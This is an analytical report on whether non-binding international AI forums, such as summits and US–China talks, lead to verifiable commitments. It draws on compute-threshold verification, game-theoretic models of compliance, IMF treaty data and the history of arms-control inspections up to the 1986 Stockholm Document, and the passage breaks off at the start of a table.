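# Do Non-Binding International Forums on AI Lead to Verifiable Commitments?

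## What is a talk-based forum, and what counts as a verifiable commitment?

Governments discuss the risks of artificial intelligence at summits, in United Nations meetings and in bilateral talks. Nearly all of these are talk-based forums, which are recurring international meetings that issue statements or voluntary promises and have no power to inspect anyone. Most of what they issue is non-binding, meaning that the government or company making the promise takes on no obligation under international law. An outsider could check some of these promises, such as one to report every training run above a stated amount of computation, but not others, such as one to keep humans in control of military AI.

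The US and Chinese leaders have already promised human control over AI, but it isn't clear that they made the same promise. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In an interview the next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then only "major" ones. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase that doesn't mention weapons.

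Even if the two sides agreed on a text, a foreign inspector would still need to know what counts as control, and states have argued about this for more than ten years. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), some governments hold that the law of armed conflict requires "meaningful human control", which implies constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others hold that the human involvement required depends on the circumstances. A compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", won broad support in 2025, but states soon disagreed over whether existing law requires it.

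A deeper problem is that inspectors have nothing to measure. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes can leave the same log entry, at the same console, as one who approves whatever the software proposes. Nuclear inspectors once faced a similar problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, but they see no equivalent for AI software. Researchers trying to reverse-engineer neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

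The reporting promise relies on a compute threshold, which is a limit or reporting trigger stated as the number of calculations used to train a model, such as 10²⁶. The chips that do these calculations are physical objects with a known top speed, so a site with *N* chips, each performing at most *r* operations a second, cannot perform more than *N* × *r* × *t* operations in *t* seconds. For example, in round numbers, 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second need about 116 days at full speed to reach 10²⁶. If inspectors can account for all but 20 days' worth of the site's chip time over a year, the unexplained remainder is about a sixth of the threshold, too little to hide a reportable run at that site.

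*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out a full procedure for verifying a ban on large training runs, most of which also applies to a reporting rule. Inspectors first locate the chips, either through self-reports and site visits or by tracking them from the factory. They then exclude sites too small to matter. Each remaining site keeps a record of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, for instance by re-running some of the declared work. The site must then show that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to have committed a violation.

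It is hard to say which data centres are too small to matter, because many small ones could train one model together. Scher and Thiergart say most of the verification methods they review need years of research. Physical inspection could begin at once if governments let inspectors in.

A commitment is verifiable if it is precise enough, and tied to something observable enough, that an outsider could establish whether its maker kept it. Verification happens when someone other than the maker, with enough access to detect a breach, actually checks. The reporting promise is verifiable today in the limited sense that people know roughly what access a checker would need. The human-control promise is not, and better access alone would not make it so.

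However, the reporting promise is easier to check partly because it concerns a proxy, whereas the human-control promise concerns what people are actually worried about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier could establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than X operations and still not know whether the rule addressed the danger that prompted it.

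### Levels of oversight

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort 128 arms control agreements into four levels of oversight, and find nearly 40 per cent of them at the bottom. Their scale has no place for peer review, which belongs just below the top. Applied to the promise to report large training runs, the levels look like this:

- **None.** The developer or government makes the promise, and no procedure follows.
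- **Consultation.** Another party that suspects an unreported run can raise it. Nothing obliges the promiser to give a satisfying answer.
- **Self-reporting.** The promiser files the figures. Nobody tests them.
- **Peer review.** Experts from other governments read the filing, question whoever wrote it and publish a judgment. They work from what the promiser hands over.
- **Independent verification.** An outside body has access rights of its own. It may make on-site inspections, which are visits by foreign or international inspectors to the place where the limited activity would occur.

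The important step is from self-reporting to peer review, because someone other than the party that made the commitment then checks it. But a reviewer who sees only that party's documents will catch contradictions and gaps, and will probably miss a data centre that the documents leave out. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction between confirming that declared activity happened as described and confirming that no undeclared activity exists. Peer review can do some of the first and very little of the second.

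UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural body, uses a process similar to peer review to assess how ready a country is to govern AI. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) describes these assessments as joint work with each state and its national bodies. They measure preparation rather than compliance, so they resemble peer review more in method than in function.

Confidence-building measures do not fit on this scale. They are steps, such as advance notice or data exchange, that reduce the fear of surprise without limiting what anyone may build. One example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. Even this channel needs precise terms. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents,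 and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

### Legal force is a separate question

People often picture a ladder with loose declarations at the bottom and inspected treaties at the top. This mixes up two things. Legal force determines what a state owes if it breaks its word, and checking determines whether anyone finds out. The United Nations' *Report of the Panel of Government Experts on verification* already applied the idea of compliance to "treaties, agreements and commitments" together. All four combinations exist:

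| | Outsiders check | No outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Legally binding** | New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026: each side had the right to 18 inspections a year | Biological Weapons Convention: a ban with no verification protocol |
| **Not binding** | A voluntary halt to nuclear test explosions, which foreign seismic stations can detect | Political Declaration on military AI, 2023: endorsing states choose what to publish |

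New START shows how specific a verifiable commitment can be. Its inspection rules allowed the United States to confirm the actual number of warheads on randomly selected Russian missiles, according to a US account in *Verification Compliance and Enforcement* (2015). The Biological Weapons Convention is equally binding in law, but Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol in 2001 and that reporting remains voluntary.

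Most AI promises fall in the lower right cell. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures that states "should" take. Under one of them, military AI should be auditable, but by the state's own "relevant defense personnel". The only reporting duty is to release "appropriate information" about implementation.

The lower left cell is the interesting one for AI because it would allow checking without waiting for a treaty. The test moratorium is an imperfect example. Seismometers detect large explosions whether or not the testing state agrees to it, but small tests are harder to detect, and nobody has agreed on a procedure for settling doubts. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose a more deliberate approach called demonstrative verification, in which a state that wants to be believed sets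 up measures to prove its own compliance to an international audience. They want a detailed protocol and open data in place of intelligence estimates, possibly with independent observers. The state still designs the check, so its credibility depends largely on whether outsiders can reject a weak one.

Governments have ordinary reasons to prefer the bottom row. Non-binding instruments are quicker to adopt, and K4DD says they attract participants more easily because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The lack of a penalty also makes a long list of signatories weak evidence that any of them gave something up.

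### Who meets, and what they can issue

AI forums come in five types, with some overlap.

- **Leaders' summits.** Heads of government or ministers attend, along with invited companies and researchers. The main series began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023; a separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers defence. Summits issue declarations and can collect pledges from companies, as the Seoul summit did in 2024.
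- **United Nations processes.** These are open to all member states, or to all parties to a given treaty. They produce resolutions, reports and sometimes draft treaty text. Procedure matters a lot here: the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva works by consensus, so one objector can stop it, while the General Assembly can vote.
- **Clubs of like-minded states.** The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are examples. Officials from member governments agree principles and recommendations. A club can also write a treaty, and the Council of Europe has done so for AI, though Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, reported that no signatory had ratified it as of March 2026.
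- **Bilateral talks.** Officials from two governments meet, usually in private. They can issue separate accounts of one conversation, as in Shenzhen, or set up a hotline. They can also negotiate mutual inspections, which is how New START came about.
- **Unofficial expert dialogues.** Scientists, former officials and company staff attend in a personal capacity. They can publish a joint statement or a technical proposal. They cannot promise anything on a government's behalf.

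A talk-based forum can do work that leads to a binding agreement. The Geneva expert group's mandate is to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so its work could end in a binding protocol or in another statement. It is a talk-based forum until states adopt a protocol.

Governments attend these forums, but inspectors would need access to companies' buildings. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the OECD and UNESCO recommendations address governments, not private companies. Companies train most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A government that promises to report large training runs is therefore relying on information from firms it may not be able to compel.

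### Three tests

Whether a forum led anywhere depends on three things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A fair test of a promise's **precision** is whether two hostile readers, given all the facts, would agree on whether it was kept. The Political Declaration fails this test because its two pages use "appropriate" or "appropriately" ten times, and each use leaves a state to judge its own conduct.

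To meet the checking criterion, participants must have accepted checks by others. Independent verification counts as a full pass and peer review as a partial one. Self-reporting does not count, however detailed the forms.

**Effect** is whether behaviour differed from what would have happened anyway. Compliance can be a misleading sign of effect, because it means only that behaviour matches the promise, whatever the cause. A developer with no plans for a training run above 10²⁶ operations can promise to report such runs, admit inspectors and be found fully compliant without having changed anything. Its promise lacks depth, which is how far a commitment requires its maker to depart from existing plans.

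A government can make a precise commitment without agreeing to inspections. Precision may even make governments less willing to accept inspectors, because it makes a breach harder to deny. Baker and colleagues also stress that AI companies hold highly sensitive information, including model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and that inspection could expose it. A government that intends to comply fully might therefore still have a legitimate reason to keep foreign inspectors out.

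Verifying that a party kept a commitment also doesn't show that the commitment changed its behaviour. The usual problem is a selection effect, where a promise seems to have changed behaviour because the parties who made it were already willing to behave that way. The United States, Russia and China are not among the 111 signatories of the treaty banning cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has still made using these weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. They may be right, but the number of signatures can't show it, because a treaty signed only by states already willing to comply could also have many signatories.

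Conversely, a vague declaration that nobody checks might still shift what officials treat as normal. It would then pass the test of effect but fail the tests of precision and checking. Such an effect is very hard to demonstrate, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the meeting. The best available substitutes are comparisons with similar states or companies that stayed outside, and signs that a participant gave something up to keep its promise, for example by cancelling a programme or delaying a release it had already scheduled.

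## Why might talk without inspection change behaviour?

A promise that nobody inspects can still hold if breaking it is a bad bet. Let *g* be what a government or company would gain by cheating, *p* the chance that others would catch it, and *L* what it would then lose. It keeps the promise if

*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

Suppose *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, in whatever units the party uses to compare outcomes. Then the promise holds only if *p* is at least 0.25. If journalists and foreign intelligence services give only *p* = 0.1, the expected loss from cheating is 4, so the party does better by cheating. At that level of detection, the promise holds only if the gain falls to 4 or the loss rises to 100.

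A talk-based forum could therefore work without inspectors in three ways. It could change what participants believe about the danger of an activity, which lowers *g*. It could put their reputations at stake, which raises *L*. Or it could spread information about what they are doing, which raises *p*.

A government's beliefs about the danger affect whether it keeps its promise. Suppose it expects to gain 16 from a forbidden training run but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident in which it would lose 60. Its net gain is 16 − 6 = 10. If scientists at a forum convince it that the chance is really 20 per cent, the net gain drops to 16 − 12 = 4, and it keeps the promise even at *p* = 0.1. Better information about the danger changes *g* only to the extent that the accident would hurt the government running the risk, so it has little effect if most of the damage would fall on other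 countries.

Reputation matters because other governments can resent the breach of a specific public promise. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted US and Soviet missile defences. Without the treaty, the United States would have answered a Soviet defence system with a suitable military or political response. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked general hostility and endangered cooperation for a long time. A summit declaration presumably raises *L* by less than a treaty does. Because *p* multiplies *L*, the risk to reputation deters little when detection is unlikely. Adding 10 to *L* adds 5 to the expected loss at *p* = 0.5, but only 1 at *p* = 0.1.

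The information channel is less obvious, because *p* is the chance that someone sees the act multiplied by the chance that others then agree it broke the promise. If these are 0.5 and 0.2, *p* is 0.1. If a forum only clarified the wording, and this raised the second number to 0.5, *p* would rise to 0.25 without any inspection. The forum would still need information about the act itself. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai points out that treaty regimes gather such information in very different ways, and that in the nuclear non-proliferation regime the treaty organisation carries out inspections itself. A talk-based forum has to rely on the press, satellites, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence.

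### When talk is enough

If nobody gains by deviating, *g* is zero or negative and the promise holds even when *p* is zero. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Two governments that set up a hotline have to agree on who answers it and in which language, and neither has any reason to break that agreement. The same is true of a shared definition of a serious AI incident, provided that the definition doesn't oblige anyone to report incidents. Governments may bargain hard over whose definition to use, but once they settle on one, each is better off using it.

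A limit on what anyone may build, by contrast, usually gives each side a reason to cheat. Each may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but prefer even more to be the only one that doesn't restrain itself. Agreeing on the common interest doesn't remove that incentive. A forum's long record of successful coordination can therefore be weak evidence that its members would keep to such a limit.

### What costless statements can reveal

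Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot check it. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver has to act on what the sender says. The paper shows that the sender in effect divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

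Suppose one government knows how dangerous a type of AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second government knows only that every level is equally likely, and wants its caution to match the danger as closely as possible. The first wants the second to be 0.1 more cautious than that, perhaps because they are competitors. The first can't credibly report an exact figure, because the second knows it would always be tempted to exaggerate a little.

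However, it can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The second government responds with the midpoint of the reported range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the first government wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers the lower response if the danger is below 0.3 and the higher one if it is above, so it gains nothing by lying. If the gap between what the two governments want grows to 0.25 or more, this message stops being credible.

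Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and that talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. Even shared interests don't guarantee full honesty, because a receiver who expects meaningless messages will ignore an honest sender.

If signing a promise to comply has no downside, the signature alone doesn't help anyone tell an honest government from one that plans to cheat. Both will sign, because a government that plans to cheat wants its rivals to hold back just as much as an honest one does.

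Claims about danger can be more credible than claims of restraint, because others can check some of them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. Publishing a dangerous-behaviour test that foreign researchers can repeat on their own models is close to verifiable disclosure. If a laboratory says it has stopped a training run, that is close to cheap talk unless somebody can check. Forums without inspections should therefore be better at persuading rivals that a technology is dangerous than that everyone has stopped building it.

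### Do promises cause compliance?

Most research on whether promises change behaviour concerns treaties. Chayes and Chayes belong to what its critics call the managerial school, which treats non-compliance mainly as a problem to solve rather than an offence to punish. They assume that states tend to comply, and acknowledge that nobody can prove this by counting cases. For example, Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while invading Iran and Kuwait, which is hard to convert into a measure of how often it complied.

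Their reasons for the assumption are mostly about how governments work. Officials don't have time to weigh the pros and cons of every rule again, so a ministry that has adopted one follows it by default, and anyone who wants to break it has to justify doing so. Officials also feel an obligation to obey the law. Finally, negotiation can change what a government wants. Many agencies have to agree on a national position before talks begin, then revise it as the talks go on, and in the process they "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests".

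On this view, deliberate cheating is fairly unusual. Most breaches come from unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or social and economic changes a government couldn't control. More dialogue is a sensible response to all of these because it lets governments settle what a rule means and arrange technical help, and it makes everyone's conduct more visible.

Only some of these arguments apply to non-binding promises. The argument about learning applies best, since governments can discover their interests in a forum that never produces a treaty. Chayes and Chayes even defend vague agreements on this ground, as the possible beginning of more serious attention to a problem. The argument from routine applies only where an official has turned the promise into an instruction that other officials follow, and the argument from a sense of legal obligation does not apply, at least directly.

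Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but argue that this is weak evidence about enforcement. They imagine a school board member who compares concerts in her own district, where the number of rehearsals has fallen by 75 per cent, with concerts in a rival district that hasn't cut its support for music. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may comply with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them.

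Their model of two countries cutting tariffs shows why deeper agreements need enforcement. Both start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would gain by secretly keeping its tariffs up while the other cut. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. If the only punishment is to suspend the agreement, a suspension of two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent suspension can protect a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the need for larger penalties behind more demanding promises does not.

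They also doubt that confusion explains most breaches. In eleven international fisheries commissions, the main offenders were often developed states that could have afforded to monitor their own fleets. Trade violations happened largely because domestic industries wanted protection, and few governments claimed to have misread the rules.

The two schools disagree about why rules on oil pollution from tankers succeeded. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but it had little effect, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The regime then began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. The managerial school credits transparency, because inspectors can see a tank but rarely see a discharge. Downs and colleagues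 add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. In the model, *p* and *L* both rose, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

The two schools disagree less than they first appear to. Chayes and Chayes also want transparency, partly because parties expect to gain less from cheating if they think they will be exposed. Neither school gives much reason to expect burdensome limits to hold when nobody can see whether the parties keep them.

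Downs and colleagues, who belong to the enforcement school, also concede that changes in ideas, technology and prices have done more for international cooperation than all dispute resolution and enforcement combined. This supports the belief channel, since a government that comes to see an activity as harmful to itself needs little policing. They object on practical grounds that policymakers know much more about raising penalties than about changing each other's minds.

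### A test with IMF data

To find out whether promises change behaviour, researchers need to compare governments that promised with similar governments that didn't. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty allows a comparison close to this. Members choose whether and when to accept the article, which commits them not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and no punishment for refusing, so any effect probably comes from members' concern for their reputation.

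*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) compared members that had accepted the article with members that had not, controlling for a range of measurable differences. Those that had accepted it were up to 27 per cent less likely to restrict payments. Simmons argued that governments use the commitment to convince sceptical markets that they will keep their economies open, and that breaking it damages their reputation.

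von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. The raw difference is huge. Governments restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations after acceptance, compared with 76 per cent of those for members that had not accepted. But much of the change came too early for the promise to have caused it. Beginning about four years before acceptance, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. With other measured factors held constant, a country's behaviour in those four years was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already accepted.

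The IMF's own procedure helps to explain this, because its staff encourage members to remove their restrictions before accepting the article. Causes that nobody can measure, such as a government's support for open markets, may also make it more likely both to promise and to comply. Von Stein built a statistical model that tries to allow for such causes, and concluded that accepting the article did little by itself to constrain governments.

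Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can select for willing governments and also constrain their behaviour later, so evidence of selection doesn't rule out an effect. They also criticised von Stein's method for its strong statistical assumptions, and argued that selection bias explains little of the gap between the two sets of results.

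The timing is strong evidence that a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories exaggerates the effect of signing, but it doesn't show that the effect is zero. A government might have removed its restrictions early so that it could accept the article, in which case the prospect of the promise helped cause the change. Simmons and von Stein disagree about the harder question of whether the government could have kept the restrictions off without the promise once a new finance minister or a currency crisis arrived.

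The comparison is probably too favourable to AI forums. Article VIII is legally binding, its subject is fairly precise, and the IMF holds annual consultations with its members. If the effect of a promise is hard to find under those conditions, it will be harder to find for a vague declaration that no institution follows up.

### Why choose a promise that isn't binding?

Treaties are slow and have become rarer, so the realistic alternative to a non-binding declaration is often no agreement at all. According to *Stagnation and Dynamics in International Lawmaking*, states deposited at least 34 new multilateral treaties with the United Nations in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only nine between 2005 and 2010 and none in the following three years.

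Informal agreements are quicker to conclude and easier to revise when circumstances change. Ease of revision matters more when nobody knows how burdensome a rule will be. A government that agrees to a compute threshold today might find in two years that the threshold catches harmless models or misses dangerous ones. If it can easily correct the mistake, it may accept a stricter threshold at the start.

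It is easier to assess that argument by separating an agreement's legal form, the depth of its obligations, and review, meaning any procedure for examining whether the parties did what they promised. Governments can trade these features against each other. A government that fears legal liability may accept a binding text only if the obligations are shallow or there is no outside review. The same government might accept deeper obligations or more searching review if the text is not binding. Pressing for a treaty could therefore produce a binding agreement that requires very little of its parties.

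But Guzman argues in *Design of International Agreements* that a non-binding agreement is less credible than a treaty because it represents a lower level of commitment. Leaving out monitoring and dispute resolution has a similar effect, because these procedures identify and publicise violations. In the model, a non-binding form lowers *L* and a lack of review lowers *p*. A typical summit declaration does both. The case for flexibility doesn't require this, since governments could keep the informal text and add review.

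Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements modest so that they can break the rules when domestic pressure is strong enough. If AI agreements are similar, their weakness is deliberate, and better drafting wouldn't fix it.

### When inspections are the obstacle

A government that isn't cheating may refuse inspections because they could expose secrets such as model weights. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this concern has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off.

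Their model is a fuller version of *p* × *L* ≥ *g*. One state might secretly arm and another watches it. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ, and success reveals itself. If it hasn't succeeded, the watching state notices it with probability τ. The overall chance of discovery is therefore

*p* = λ + τ(1 − λ)

If λ is 0.1 and *p* has to reach 0.25, τ must be about 0.17. The loss *L* is the collapse of the agreement, which had spared both sides the cost of a race, so the model doesn't require a world police force. The gain *g* is the expected advantage from new weapons minus the cost of building them.

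Coe and Vaynman assume that other states will learn when a state has succeeded in building a new weapon, because that state will want to bargain with it. This assumption may not suit AI. A government that had secretly trained a powerful model might prefer to use it quietly, and then detection would depend on τ alone.

An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, which is called the transparency requirement. It must also meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. As an invented example, suppose outside intelligence gives *p* = 0.1 and each site opened to inspectors adds 0.03. Reaching 0.25 takes five sites. If the inspected government can safely open eight, any number from five to eight will work. If it can safely open only three, *p* stops at 0.19 and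 no amount of inspection satisfies both sides.

Both governments can be sincere when this happens. Iraq obstructed inspections of presidential palaces after it had ended its weapons programmes. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him.

Coe and Vaynman expect agreements when outsiders can see enough without inspections, as with the large warships that naval powers limited between the world wars, or when inspections are necessary but reveal few other secrets. They expect weapons that are small, quick to build or similar to civilian goods to be harder to limit, and give cyber weapons as an example. A large data centre is easier to see than a cyber weapon, but the computation inside it is no easier to see. Private ownership can also make inspections safer if the owners play no part in national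 security.

They support the theory with government documents from three periods. Without that evidence, the trade-off could be judged severe simply because talks failed. Their most quoted figure is that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of all arming over two centuries. This measures the size of the cases, not how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

Under this theory, talk can still be useful because negotiators can work together on the technical challenge of verification. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes this challenge as sharing proof of compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage. In the 1980s, for instance, US officials devised a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. In the invented example, a better method would raise *p*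 by more than 0.03 per site, so three sites might be enough. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a trusted third party that reports only whether a state has complied, although a state may fear that its rival's spies will infiltrate the third party.

### What to expect from a forum without inspections

The theories make different predictions, and each would be in trouble if certain things happened.

| Theory | Expected result without inspections | Evidence against it |
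|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Participants learn from each other where their interests overlap. Bare promises to comply reveal almost nothing. | Parties that plan to cheat refuse to sign, although signing is free. |
| Managerial school | Compliance improves as meetings clarify terms and weaker states get help. | Capable governments that understand the terms keep breaking them. |
| Enforcement school | Parties keep cheap promises, and break or dilute expensive ones. | Parties repeatedly give up something valuable with no penalty in prospect. |
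| Selection | Signatories behave well, but already did so before signing. | Behaviour changes after signing, and similar non-signatories don't change. |
| Transparency and security | Rivals limit only what outsiders can already see. | Rivals keep a costly limit on something hidden. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A forum might attract governments that are already willing to act, help them coordinate, and still fail to restrain any others.

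Promises that require no sacrifice do little to distinguish between theories, because nearly every theory predicts that parties will keep them. Promises that became harder to keep after they were made, for example because a competitor pulled ahead, are more informative. Even then, promises about hidden activities are difficult to learn from, because a government could keep or break one for years without outsiders being able to tell.

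## Which security dialogues ended in inspections?

Most arms control agreements never gave foreign inspectors access. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament. They found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. Governments accepted independent verification in 17 agreements in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired.

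Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same database and found 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. If both teams counted in the same way, outsiders could check about a quarter of the 128 agreements, and 17 of those, roughly half, date from the 1990s. The end of the Cold War made many of that decade's agreements possible, so the 17 should not be counted as independent successes.

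An agreement can be verified without visits from inspectors. Wan and colleagues list SALT, the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, among the achievements of a golden age of inspection. But Coe and Vaynman class SALT I as a deal without inspections, which became possible because satellites had improved enough for each side to watch the other's missiles. A list that starts in 1959 also leaves out the Allied officials who supervised German disarmament after the First World War. Coe and Vaynman cite documents in which the British and French governments treated that supervision as effective.

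Even a quarter probably overestimates how often dialogue leads to outside checks. The database lists only agreements, so its total of 128 excludes talks that collapsed or continued without reaching one. Each agreement also counts once, whatever its importance, so the 1817 entry, presumably the deal that limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes, counts as much as a global treaty.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, an academic book on when rivals accept monitoring, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, more than the Uppsala project does. It includes any written agreement, as well as terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. If none of the additional agreements allowed outside checks, the share that did would fall to about 15 per cent. The true share under this definition is somewhat higher, because some of them, including Versailles,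 allowed outside checks.

### Scoring the agreements

*Trust but Quantify*, by a third Uppsala team (Wan, Miars and colleagues), tried to measure how strong the checks were in 31 agreements. It scored each agreement from 0 to 100, based on six features such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether a state could delay or refuse a check. START I, the US–Soviet nuclear treaty of 1991, scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). The Open Skies treaty, which allows observation flights, scored 36.47, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82.

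Agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. But the team found that multilateral agreements had weaker verification than bilateral ones even when the weapons were equally dangerous. It attributes this to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow each had the motive and ability to demand thorough checks from the other.

The scores are less exact than their decimal places make them look. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the Convention has no inspectors and the Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. The team gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and a treaty with one simple, broad right of inspection apparently scores badly under that formula. Users of the team's online tool can change the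 weights and see how the ranking changes.

All three Uppsala analyses came out of a research sprint in April 2026. More than 20 teams took part online over two days, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The teams had very little time to check how someone else had coded a treaty. For instance, Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that only bilateral treaties in their data protect spy satellites from interference or ban concealment. But Article XV of the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, does both.

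The sprint's findings on who carries out inspections are more plausible because they match what one would expect. The parties inspect each other 95 per cent of the time in bilateral treaties, while an international institution carries out the inspections 47 per cent of the time in multilateral ones. These percentages seem to be shares of mechanisms, since they would fit 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, so a treaty with many kinds of inspection would count many times. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also found that whether a treaty was bilateral or multilateral best predicted the type of inspection.

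It is less clear that institutions make agreements succeed. In a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, Lippert scored agreements on conventional weapons since the First World War by how much authority the parties handed to others. Success was only weakly related to the total authority handed over, but strongly related to the presence of third-party states or international organisations. The strong relationship could be a selection effect, since governments may be more willing to invite outsiders into agreements they already expect to keep.

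Finding out whether a dialogue produced the inspections that followed it requires studying individual cases, because counts like these can't show cause. Three cases are especially useful because each began with non-binding talks or technical studies. At least one treaty followed in each case, so these cases can't show how often dialogue fails.

### From voluntary notice to inspectors in Europe

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened in Helsinki in July 1973 and ended there on 1 August 1975. CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) lists 35 participants, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European state. They signed it as a non-binding text.

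One part of it, the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, dealt with military exercises, which governments feared could hide preparations for an attack. It therefore called for at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but stated that this "rests upon a voluntary basis". For the Soviet Union, the measure covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of its territory. Host states could choose whether to invite foreign observers.

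The weakness of these terms became obvious in September 1981, when the Soviet Union held an exercise called Zapad-81 with about 100,000 troops during a political crisis in neighbouring Poland. Moscow announced the exercise but didn't give its name or the number of troops, both of which the Final Act asked for. Other governments could point to these omissions because the text listed what a notice should contain, but they had no right to inspect the exercise.

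They could demand more at follow-up meetings. At the Madrid meeting, which ended in September 1983, the participants agreed to hold a separate conference on military confidence-building. The agreed terms of reference required new measures to cover Europe as far as the Urals, be politically binding, and come with "adequate forms of verification".

That conference met in Stockholm from January 1984 to September 1986 and produced the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), which introduced prior notice, observation and an annual calendar of certain military activities. The document is dated 19 September because delegates stopped the official clock to meet their deadline. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, says agreement was reached on 22 September and calls it the first arms control agreement since SALT II.

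The new rules also allowed any participating state that doubted another's compliance to request an inspection, which the other state could not refuse. It had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they could stay for 48 hours. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

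The Stockholm Document was not a treaty, but foreign inspectors could check on site whether states were complying with it. AI forums have yet to produce a non-binding commitment that can be checked this way.

Later agreements extended the checks from exercises to the forces themselves.

| Agreement | What it covers | Foreign checks that a state must accept |
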